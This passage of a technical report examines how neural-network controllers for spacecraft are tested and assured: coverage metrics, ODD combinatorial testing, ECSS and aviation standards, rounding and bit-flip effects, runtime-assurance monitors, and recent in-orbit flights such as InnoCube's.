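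Boundary and strong activation coverage would both rise with a test at 2.1, because it pushes both neurons above their training ranges. They would rise just as much with a start at 1.95, which converges. These measures can help testers find unfamiliar inputs, but they can't be used to identify which of those inputs are dangerous.

A score of 100% may also be impossible to reach. A ReLU output is never negative, so no test can push either neuron's output below a training range that starts at zero. The second neuron's output never exceeds the first's, so it can never be the highest in its layer.

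Researchers have adapted MC/DC to networks as well. The tests must show that a change in one neuron, while the others in its layer stay the same, changes a neuron in the next layer. A "change" can be a switch between on and off (a sign change) or a large enough change in value, which gives four variants. This requires comparing tests in pairs. According to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026), the computation for the sign-sign variant grows in proportion to

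$$|S|\,(|S|-1)\,m^2$$

for $|S|$ tests and $m$ neurons. With 1,000 tests and the 96 hidden neurons of the comet-landing network, this is about 9 billion. Ten times as many tests would make it 100 times larger.

### Neuron coverage as a predictor of faults

Usman and colleagues included one network that resembles a navigation component. TinyTaxiNet uses a runway image of 8 by 16 pixels to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A test set of 7,386 simulated images activated 68% of its neurons and achieved 28% sign-sign coverage. The team takes the low scores as a sign that the test set may be inadequate, but neuron coverage does not distinguish an inadequate test set from a network with neurons it does not need.

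The team then altered test sets for digit classifiers and checked whether 14 versions of the measures responded:

- **More variety.** Eleven versions scored highest when the 800 images covered all ten digits. Neuron coverage with a threshold of zero was already 100% with images of a single digit.
- **Adversarial images.** These contain small changes designed to cause errors. Ten versions rose when the team replaced up to a tenth of 1,000 clean images with them.
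- **Backdoor triggers.** The team had trained a network to misread any image with a white square in the corner. Only five versions rose when such images entered the test set.

The same five measures responded in all three experiments: both versions of k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage and one version of top-k coverage. Plain neuron coverage did poorly partly because it levels off too quickly. On one digit classifier, it reached its final score with only a tenth of the test set.

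Other studies measured how coverage correlates with robustness and fault detection. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that the coverage measures correlated with one another but hardly at all with robustness. Where neuron coverage did correlate, the relationship was weak and negative. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and found that sets with a larger share of error-causing adversarial images tended to have lower sign-sign coverage (a correlation of $-0.54$). *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) counted faults directly and also concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

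Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, often with artificially altered inputs. It does not show how coverage would perform on a closed-loop controller, although the one-state example gives little reason to expect it to perform well.

Coverage can be partly defended as a way to generate tests. An earlier study found that searching for inputs that raise coverage uncovers fewer defects than following the network's gradients towards an error. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) also found the coverage-driven search less effective. However, retraining a network on the gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven search had found. The two searches therefore seem to find different weaknesses, and a team could reasonably use both.

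*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than 15 coverage measures proposed from 2017 to 2024. One of them, NLC, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of that neuron's output.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC is not a valid coverage measure because adding tests can lower it. If a neuron outputs 10 and $-10$ on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and $-5$ reduces it to 62.5, even though the tests now exercise more of the neuron's range. NLC's designers had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the score is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last. In the paper's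 experiments, the order changed the score by up to 10.42%.

NLC also has no maximum, so it doesn't indicate when to stop testing. Its designers reply that network coverage is not comparable to code coverage, and that developers should make the value as high as they can. This could work for a program that generates tests, but a requirement needs a threshold.

### Cells, combinations and data density

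Engineers can instead measure how well the tests cover the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which a component is meant to work. They divide the range of each condition into bins and check which combinations of bins the tests include. A missing combination is easy to interpret, for example as a lack of tests with a low Sun and a steep approach.

The number of cells grows quickly. Six parameters with five bins each give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of bins from two different parameters appears in at least one test. There are 15 ways to choose two parameters and 25 bin combinations for each, which makes 375 pairs. Every test covers 15 pairs, so as few as 25 well-chosen tests can cover all of them.

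Those 25 tests cover only 0.16% of the cells. They include 500 of the 2,500 possible combinations of three bins, so they would miss four out of five failures that require a specific combination of three conditions.

The one-state loop can fail in this way. Suppose its starting state is 1.0 or 1.4, its actuator works at 100% or 75% strength, and a constant disturbance adds 0 or 0.2 to $dx/dt$. From a positive starting state, the loop recovers if that state is below twice the actuator strength minus the disturbance.

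| Start | Actuator strength | Disturbance | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0 | 2.0 | Recovers |
| 1.0 | 75% | 0.2 | 1.3 | Recovers |
| 1.4 | 100% | 0.2 | 1.8 | Recovers |
| 1.4 | 75% | 0 | 1.5 | Recovers |
| 1.4 | 75% | 0.2 | 1.3 | Diverges |

The first four tests cover every pair of values, and all four pass. Only the combination of all three adverse values fails. A different set of four tests would have included that combination, but the pairwise criterion does not favor that set.

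A component can still fail inside a cell after tests have covered every cell. If a cell spans starting states from 1.8 to 2.2, a successful test at 1.9 marks it as covered, even if the component would fail from another state in that range.

The Canadian company MDA Space is trying combinatorial testing on a network that looks for anomalies in telemetry from space robots. The network runs on the ground and assists human operators. In *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics*, Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues (2025) report that covering single values took 21 tests, pairs 441, triples 1,384 and combinations of four 3,970. The best models passed all 21 single-value tests but only about 96% of each larger set, so the combinations exposed errors that the single-value tests missed. The results are preliminary, and the totals imply that fewer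 than 1% of the test cases were free of anomalies, so the tests provide almost no evidence about false alarms.

Gasperski and colleagues cite a finding that combinations of up to six values reveal about 99% of defects in conventional software. They give no such figure for neural networks and are still studying whether the method can tell good models from bad ones.

A count of covered cells also does not measure data density, the number of examples in or near each cell. If 10,000 samples were spread uniformly at random across 15,625 cells, about 53% of the cells would be empty and many others would contain a single sample. Real datasets are much less even. The dataset for the cloned comet-landing network had plenty of examples along optimal trajectories but hardly any in the regions where navigation errors took the vehicle.

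### The ECSS machine-learning handbook

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) is the main European guidance on these questions for space projects. It supports the ECSS standards and contains recommendations, not requirements. According to the handbook, it was needed because the existing software-quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms and are not adapted to learning systems.

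The handbook recommends defining the ODD first and then comparing the dataset with it, including worst cases and corner cases. Developers should keep the test data separate, use it only once to evaluate the chosen model, and never add artificially generated variations to it. The handbook gives 80/10/10 or 70/20/10 as common training/validation/test splits for fewer than 10,000 samples, and 98/1/1 as appropriate for more than a million.

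These percentages do not guarantee enough test data for a requirement. A tenth of 10,000 samples gives 1,000 for testing, and even if the network handled all of them correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate would be about 0.3%.

The handbook also recommends testing parts of the ODD separately, such as images taken in dim light. It leaves the project to choose the bins, the required share of covered cells and the number of samples per cell.

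ECSS distinguishes two kinds of robustness, giving equivalent answers to similar inputs and still working when inputs are abnormal. The recommended tests include added noise, adversarial inputs and data from outside the training distribution. The handbook describes neuron coverage as a proxy for how effective a test set is and lists three tools for measuring or increasing it. It sets no threshold and does not discuss the studies that found little connection between neuron coverage and faults.

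The handbook covers formal methods for checking output bounds, robustness to input changes and closed-loop robustness, but warns that verification becomes difficult for any nontrivial model. It recommends using these methods with care and confirming the results by sampling. This assessment is more pessimistic than the recent competition results justify for small control networks, but it is still reasonable for large vision networks.

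One of its few numerical targets for performance concerns the F1 score of a classifier, which combines precision $p$ (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall $r$ (the share of real cases that the network finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}.$$

As a rule of thumb, ECSS considers a score above 0.9 very good and recommends discarding algorithms below 0.8, but notes that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. A hazard detector that raises no false alarms but misses 18% of boulders scores 0.90, which could be unacceptable for a lander. The score also does not apply to a network that outputs thrust commands.

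ECSS sorts software into categories A to D according to the consequences of a failure and whether anything else can compensate for it. The handbook excludes category A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, for example by killing someone, with nothing else to prevent this. Software whose failure could cause the loss of a mission is in category B if it has no backup, and in category C if suitable hardware, category B software or an operational procedure can compensate. The handbook could therefore cover a neural guidance network for an uncrewed lander. Such a network would preferably run inside a "safety cage" of conventional software that limits its effects.

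### PASSIONS and the KP Labs project

An ESA-funded study proposed firmer rules a year before the handbook appeared. The PASSIONS Consortium's *Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-board Software* (2023) combines the machine-learning development life cycle with the ECSS software life cycle. It also proposes quality measures for data and models, with target values for each criticality level, but its summary does not list the values.

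According to the study, highly critical systems must undergo both formal verification and testing, while simulation and several kinds of tests are enough for less critical systems. When the study team tried the available tools for verifying individual networks, it found that they handled only particular architectures, were hard to use and did not scale to industrial problems. The team therefore also recommends a safety cage for highly critical systems.

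A project would therefore have to use formal verification that the study team itself considered immature. Tools have improved since 2023, so part of this objection may no longer apply. The team had not yet applied its method to a real case and listed doing so as the next step.

The Polish company KP Labs, Airbus Defence and Space, and ESA began another project on 11 April 2025. According to ESA, it aims to produce a verification plan, recommendations and a software framework, which the team will try on telemetry anomaly detection, vision-based navigation and Earth observation. The partners hope to extend the ECSS handbook and eventually establish an industry-wide standard. ESA lists two 2026 conference talks, both about telemetry, and neither covers vision-based navigation, the use case closest to GNC. One of the talks is on formal verification and conformal prediction.

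### Numerical thresholds in space and aviation rules

Standards for conventional code set firm coverage thresholds. The civil-aviation standard DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and branch or statement coverage for the next levels down. The 2022 edition of NASA's software rules, NPR 7150.2, requires 100% MC/DC for safety-critical components. The European space software standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, requires 100% statement and branch coverage for category A and B software, and 100% MC/DC for category A.

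The single input $x = 0$ is enough to meet all of these thresholds for the one-state network's code. The rules remain useful for the conventional software around a network, such as input scaling and limit checks. Gasperski and colleagues conclude that NASA's software rules, NASA's software safety standard and the ECSS software standards do not account for machine learning.

Aviation has made more progress on a process for learned components than on numerical criteria. EASA's guidance, from which the ECSS handbook takes its definition of the ODD, sorts applications into three levels. Level 1 assists a human, Level 2 works with one, and Level 3 acts with more autonomy. The guidance first covered Level 1, and EASA added Level 2 in 2024. A lander that steers itself would be closest to Level 3.

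The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE formed a joint group on AI in 2019, which has more than 500 members. According to the ECSS handbook, the group's first report listed the ways machine learning does not fit existing aviation practice, and a standard for developing and certifying learned components was to follow in 2023. The handbook was published in November 2024, so its account of aviation was already out of date.

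| Document or project | Numbers it sets | What it leaves to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software standards (DO-178C, NPR 7150.2, ECSS-E-ST-40C) | Code coverage, up to 100% MC/DC | Any measure of a network's learned behaviour |
| ECSS handbook | Data splits and F1 scores, as rules of thumb | Neuron coverage, ODD coverage, robustness margins and failure rates |
| PASSIONS | Proposed targets by criticality level | Whether to adopt them, since they are not a standard |
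| KP Labs and Airbus project | None announced | Guidelines still in development |

The ECSS handbook also quotes aviation's threshold for whole systems, which requires the probability of a catastrophic event to be below $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. Demonstrating this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without such an event, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead combine evidence about the parts of a system, including backups that can take over when one part fails. To do this for a learned component, they would first need a defensible failure rate, which none of the coverage measures provides.

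## What still holds on the flight computer: rounding, bit flips and runtime monitors

Most proofs in the earlier sections treat a network as a formula in exact arithmetic whose weights never change. A flight computer rounds its results, and radiation can alter the weights in its memory. Engineers can often include a margin for rounding error in a proof, but a proof about the original network does not apply to a damaged one. They can guard against damage and other unforeseen faults with runtime assurance, an onboard monitor that replaces a controller's command when the vehicle is about to cross a safety limit.

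### Rounding and the order of addition

Neural-network software usually uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The computer rounds after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. For example, in 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, because the first rounding discards the 1, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1.

Each neuron adds up many products. A compiler may reorder these additions to make the program faster, or merge a multiplication and an addition so that the computer rounds once instead of twice. Functions such as tanh also give slightly different results in different mathematical libraries. The same trained network can therefore issue slightly different commands after a compiler update. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points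 out that ONNX, a common file format for networks, doesn't fix the order of operations.

Their clearest example is the activation function SoftSign, $x/(1+|x|)$. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as $x$ grows. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15, but 0.93749994 for an input of about 15.000003. Interval propagation relies on activation functions never decreasing, so its bounds could be wrong by a similarly small amount.

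Errors of this size matter only when a proof holds by a very small margin. In the one-state loop, the first neuron calculates $x + 1$. If $x$ is positive but below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, the sum rounds to exactly 1, the command is zero and the state grows. The loop therefore never settles at exactly zero, although the Lyapunov function proves that it should. It stays within about $10^{-7}$ of zero, a difference too small to affect any mission.

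The docking certificates by Mandal and colleagues leave less room for rounding error. They require $V$ to decrease by only $10^{-7}$ per step as it falls to $-10$ in the docking square. Near $-10$, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about $10^{-6}$ apart, so a flight computer using 32-bit arithmetic might round the required decrease to zero.

Engineers usually bound the rounding error and prove that the property holds despite any error up to that bound. If rounding changes a thrust command by at most 0.001 newtons, they prove the property for every command within 0.001 newtons of the exact one.

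### Eight-bit weights

Engineers often convert a network's weights to 8-bit integers to save memory and computing time. This quantisation causes larger errors than floating-point rounding because an 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values. If a layer's largest weight is 1.27, the computer might store every weight in that layer as a multiple of 0.01, with an error of up to 0.005. Integer sums are exact unless they overflow, so the order of addition no longer matters. But the converted network is a different function from the original, so engineers have to verify the converted network.

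Suppose the one-state network rounds the sums in its two neurons to the nearest 1/32. The sum $x + 1$ then rounds to 1 whenever $|x|$ is below 1/64, and the state settles about 0.016 away from zero. The region of attraction is still $|x| < 2$. The rounded network still meets a requirement to reach $|x| \le 0.5$, but not one to settle within 0.01 of zero.

### Proofs about the code itself

Software verifiers are more direct because they analyse a C program with its actual rounding. Manino and colleagues built the NeuroCodeBench 2.0 benchmark from 912 verification problems with known answers. The problems range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Eight verifiers had 15 minutes of computing time and 15 GB of memory for each problem. On average, they answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest.

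| Type of problem | Number | Correct, average tool | Incorrect, average tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers with 2–10 values | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Small Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| Controllers trained by reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Networks that predict how a system evolves | 35 | 0% | 0% |

The controllers are the part of the benchmark closest to spacecraft GNC, and one of their three tasks is docking in space. They have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. Verifiers that work in exact arithmetic routinely handle networks of this size, but here only CBMC solved any of the controller problems (80 of 296). Across the whole benchmark, CBMC reported 121 faults that did not exist. False proofs are more dangerous than these false alarms, and only PeSCo produced any (ten).

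ESBMC, which the team helps to develop, solved 162 problems without a mistake, but most of the whole neural networks among them were tiny. Progress has also been uneven, as the 2025 version solved 231 problems and got ten wrong, while the 2026 version got none wrong but solved only 114.

In the benchmark, Manino and colleagues took 208 properties for which exact-arithmetic tools had found counterexamples and ran those counterexamples on the C code. Of these properties, 206 still failed. This suggests that rounding seldom removes a real fault, but it doesn't show how often rounding causes a property proved in exact arithmetic to fail.

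### Bit flips

A high-energy particle passing through a memory chip can turn a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. How much this matters depends on which bit it hits. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For the number 0.5, which is $2^{-1}$, the computer adds 127 to the exponent and stores 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11111110, which is 254, and the weight becomes

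$$2^{254-127} = 2^{127} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{38}.$$

Flipping the last fraction bit would change the weight by only 0.00000006.

A bit flip can ruin a controller without producing an enormous number. In the one-state network, the first neuron's output weight is $-2$. If its sign bit flips, the command at $x = 0$ becomes 4 instead of 0, and no starting state returns to zero.

If weights are stored as 8-bit integers, one bit flip changes a weight by at most 128 steps. A weight of 0.5 stored as 64 steps of 1/128 can become $-0.5$, but not $10^{38}$. If the step is $s$ and a neuron's output never exceeds $H$, one flip in the weight connecting that neuron to the network's output changes that output by at most $128sH$. An engineer can compute $H$ by interval propagation and check whether the vehicle tolerates the change.

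Published fault tests mostly use networks that do not control spacecraft. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites simulations in which flipping one of a weight's most significant bits made a network's output nearly random. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) notes that earlier work overlooked the effect of varying the number of faults in a single run of a network.

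*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) reports a measured bit-flip rate for a small network on a programmable chip. A neutron beam that delivered $1.18 \times 10^{11}$ neutrons per square centimetre flipped 492 bits in the memory that holds the weights. Dividing the number of flips by the neutrons per square centimetre gives a cross-section of $4.17 \times 10^{-9}$ cm², and multiplying the cross-section by the particle flux gives the expected flip rate. In the beam, a bit flipped every 46 seconds on average, but the network used only 3.9% of the memory, so a flip that could affect it came about every 20 minutes. These rates apply only to the beam, and a mission would need cross-sections for the particles in its own orbit.

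### Protecting the weights

The standard protections add redundancy. Triple redundancy keeps three copies and takes a majority vote, while error-correcting memory stores extra bits to repair one flipped bit per word and detect two. Designers can also clip extreme values or simulate faults during training. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, warn that clipping mainly helps classifiers. In a network that outputs a quantity, such as a thrust command, clipping can destroy information carried by the size of the internal signals.

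Ma and Bloom propose a way to repair damaged weights without extra copies. During training, they concentrate about 95% of each layer's signal in a small set of smooth patterns. A damaged weight disturbs these patterns, so the software can detect it and estimate its correct value from the undamaged weights around it.

They tested the repair on 8-bit networks for six prediction tasks, in simulations where a third of the particle strikes flipped several neighbouring bits. They measured how long a network could run before the computer had to reload a clean copy of the weights. When they allowed the typical error to grow by 5%, the repair extended this time by a median factor of 2.04, compared with 1.62 for error-correcting memory. These results describe average error, so they don't bound the error in the worst command. The simulations also didn't corrupt the weights' scale factors or inject faults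 into the calculation itself.

Small control networks may not need anything so elaborate. The comet-landing network's 2,500 parameters occupy 10 kB as 32-bit numbers, so a computer can keep three copies and compare them before every command. The 63.5-million-parameter keypoint network from the section on navigation occupies about 254 MB, so doing the same would take much more memory and computation. Comparing copies of the parameters also doesn't catch errors in the arithmetic.

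### Switches and filters

Runtime assurance makes a faulty network tolerable as long as simpler software can step in early enough. Spacecraft have long had a crude version called safe mode, which points the solar panels at the Sun and tries to contact the ground. For the STARS programme, Hobbs and colleagues developed versions that let the spacecraft continue its mission. They define safety by inequalities $h_i(x) \ge 0$, one for each limit, such as the minimum distance to another satellite.

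A switching design passes on the network's command $u_N$ if the vehicle would stay safe, and otherwise uses a backup command $u_b$:

$$u = \begin{cases} u_N & \text{if the predicted state is safe}, \\ u_b & \text{otherwise}. \end{cases}$$

A filter instead chooses the command closest to $u_N$ that satisfies a barrier-function inequality for every limit. STARS handled 14 limits, including battery charge and component temperatures. It used a filter for most of them and a switch for those that do not fit the barrier form, such as total fuel use.

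The engineer no longer has to prove anything about the network, but does have to prove several things about the software around it.

| Part | What the engineer has to prove | Example in the one-state loop |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It raises the alarm while recovery is still possible | The alarm comes before $\lvert x\rvert$ reaches 2 |
| Backup controller | It keeps the vehicle safe from every state where it may take over | A full push towards zero recovers from any $\lvert x\rvert < 2$ |
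| Switching rule | It acts within the assumed delay and doesn't return control to a faulty network | The backup takes over within 0.1 seconds |
| Filter | A permitted command always exists, and the computer finds it in time | Keeping $x$ below 1.9 never needs a push above 1.9, and 2 is available |

The filter in the last row could require $u \le 1.9 - 2x$, which at $x = 1.5$ is a push of at least 1.1 towards zero. The healthy network commands $-2$ there, so the filter doesn't change it. If a damaged network commanded 0, the filter would change the command to $-1.1$. But if the actuator lost a quarter of its strength, it could push with only 1.5. At $x = 1.8$ the filter would require 1.7, so the guarantee would fail.

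The monitor has to watch for the last recoverable state, which can come well before the safety limit. If the requirement were $|x| \le 2.2$, a monitor that waited until 2.2 would be useless, because nothing can stop the state once it passes 2. It also has to allow for a faulty network pushing at full strength in the wrong direction until the backup takes over. If that takes $T$ seconds, the alarm has to come when $|x|$ reaches

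$$4e^{-T} - 2.$$

An error in the state estimate lowers the threshold further.

| Delay before the backup takes over | Threshold with a perfect estimate | Threshold if the estimate may be wrong by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.62 | 1.42 |
| 0.25 s | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 s | 0.43 | 0.23 |

With a half-second delay, the monitor would interrupt a healthy network at 0.5, although the network could recover from there without help.

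Computing time should not be a major obstacle for small networks. In the STARS team's tests on commercial and radiation-tolerant space processors, the longest observed run times were well below 2 milliseconds for the networks and most of the filters, and 100 milliseconds would have been fast enough.

A runtime monitor is less useful if it can't change the low-level commands. When a network outputs only attitude waypoints, a monitor at the same level can't directly control torque or speed. According to Hobbs and colleagues, such monitors tend to intervene more often than necessary.

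### Metrics for a monitor

The distance to the safety boundary is the smallest value that any $h_i$ reaches during a flight, once the limits are scaled to be comparable. In temporal logic, this is the robustness degree of the requirement "always stay safe".

The intervention rate is the share of control cycles in which the monitor changes the network's command. A low rate may mean the network is safe or the monitor misses problems, so evaluators have to consider it together with the distance to the boundary. Training can cause a high rate. The STARS team found that networks trained with runtime assurance came to depend on it in risky states unless the reward penalised each intervention.

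False alarms and detection delay trade off against each other. A monitor that checks once per second and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time has a 59% chance of at least one in 15 minutes, if the checks are independent. Waiting for three alarms in a row would almost eliminate false alarms under the same assumption, but would add two seconds to the detection delay, which is far too long for the one-state loop.

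### Why a wrong estimate is harder to catch

A monitor can check whether a spacecraft is turning too fast by comparing a gyroscope reading with a limit. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite built by the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. Its "safety cage" shuts down the neural controller if the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis. It is much harder to check whether the spacecraft's estimate of its own attitude is right.

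After launch, the team found a gyroscope bias of 0.76 degrees per second about one axis. The bias is less than 4% of the rate limit, so it hardly affects the rate check. But InnoCube calculated its attitude during the experiments by adding up gyroscope readings. Over a 15-minute experiment, an uncorrected bias would produce an attitude error of about 685 degrees, almost two full turns, without triggering the rate limit. The team corrected the bias before relying on the readings.

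If the controller and the monitor use the same wrong estimate, every check can pass while the vehicle is in danger. Detecting the error takes independent information. A lander could compare a camera-based altitude with a radar altitude. If each has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the standard deviation of their difference is 2.8 metres, and an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the two readings differ by about 8.5 metres. Smaller errors will often go unnoticed, and so will larger ones that affect both sensors equally.

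### Neural attitude control in orbit

InnoCube first flew its neural controller on 30 October 2025. The network had three hidden layers of 64 neurons, was trained entirely in simulation, and sent torque commands to three reaction wheels once per second. It turned the satellite to within one degree of the target attitude in 114 seconds, then held it there for more than four minutes. InnoCube has no star tracker, and the team measured these errors against the gyroscope-based attitude estimate. The result is therefore evidence of how well the network controlled the satellite, but doesn't establish its absolute pointing accuracy.

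The safety cage, active throughout, limited two wheels to 1,000 revolutions per minute and the third to 500, although the network had trained with a limit of 16,400. The network still worked, but a proof about its training loop would not have covered this flight because the cage had changed the actuator limits. On larger turns, the network might also have rotated the spacecraft faster than 20 degrees per second and triggered a shutdown, so Djebko and colleagues retrained it with the new limits for later tests.

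On 28 July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced that a neural network had controlled a small satellite's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. The satellite also carried a watchdog, which detects when a network approaches unverified situations, and guardrails, AFRL's name for runtime assurance. Both ran in shadow mode, where they recorded what they would have done but could not act.

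Hobbs and colleagues' 2026 paper from The Aerospace Corporation describes a sensor-pointing flight that is probably the same one, since it has the same kind of network, satellite and safety software, and the network came out of AFRL's STARS research. The paper gives results for the watchdog, a statistical model that predicts the network's performance from the activity of its neurons. Besides staying 45 degrees from the Sun, the network had to keep the sensor within 30 degrees of its target. The predicted performance began to fall after about 900 seconds, almost six minutes before the sensor left the 30-degree range at about 1,250 seconds.

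This is a useful warning time, but the network wasn't malfunctioning when it turned away from the target to avoid the Sun. If the Sun comes within 15 degrees of the target, no controller can meet both requirements, so switching to a backup would not help. One event is also too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Hobbs and colleagues leave the guardrail results to a later paper.

Shadow mode can show when a guardrail would first have intervened, but not whether the intervention would have worked, because the satellite doesn't carry it out and from then on follows a different path than it would have under the guardrail.

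### The claim of a first

The news site Infobae described AFRL's flight as the first time an AI system had directly controlled an essential spacecraft function. AFRL did not claim this in its announcement, and the record does not support it. InnoCube's test took place nine months before the announcement, although AFRL does not give the date of its flight. If AI includes systems without neural networks, the precedent is much older. According to the STARS paper, software on NASA's Deep Space One, launched in 1998, controlled the spacecraft without human supervision for a total of 24 hours.

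InnoCube's network also worked at a lower level than the one in the Aerospace Corporation paper, because it commanded the reaction wheels directly instead of choosing attitude waypoints.

### What a flight adds to the evidence

One successful flight shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 95%. It is mainly useful for checking the vehicle model, on which the simulations and proofs depend, though it tests the model only along the path the satellite took. Hobbs and colleagues reran their simulations with the satellite's actual starting conditions, and the simulated attitude was usually within 5 degrees of the real one. The differences were largest while the satellite settled after big turns. On InnoCube, flight data revealed an unexpectedly strong magnetic disturbance as well as the gyroscope bias, and the team added both to its simulation.

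A larger number of commands is not necessarily better evidence. Shield AI (2026) reports that in 24 hours a satellite executed 189 commands generated by its AI software and approved by a separate onboard system. The commands were for mission tasks such as imaging, not low-level attitude control. The company does not say how many commands the onboard system rejected, so we cannot calculate an intervention rate or a false-alarm rate.

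*Learning in Orbit* (Rowen and Chung, 2026) describes a spacecraft that controlled its attitude using a network that interprets thermal images, and that also trained a model on board. The team carried out 12 experiments over about a year. A proof completed before launch assumes frozen weights, so it would no longer apply to a network updated by onboard training. Hobbs and colleagues expect missions that train on board to rely heavily on watchdogs and guardrails, and they leave the verification of such networks to future work.
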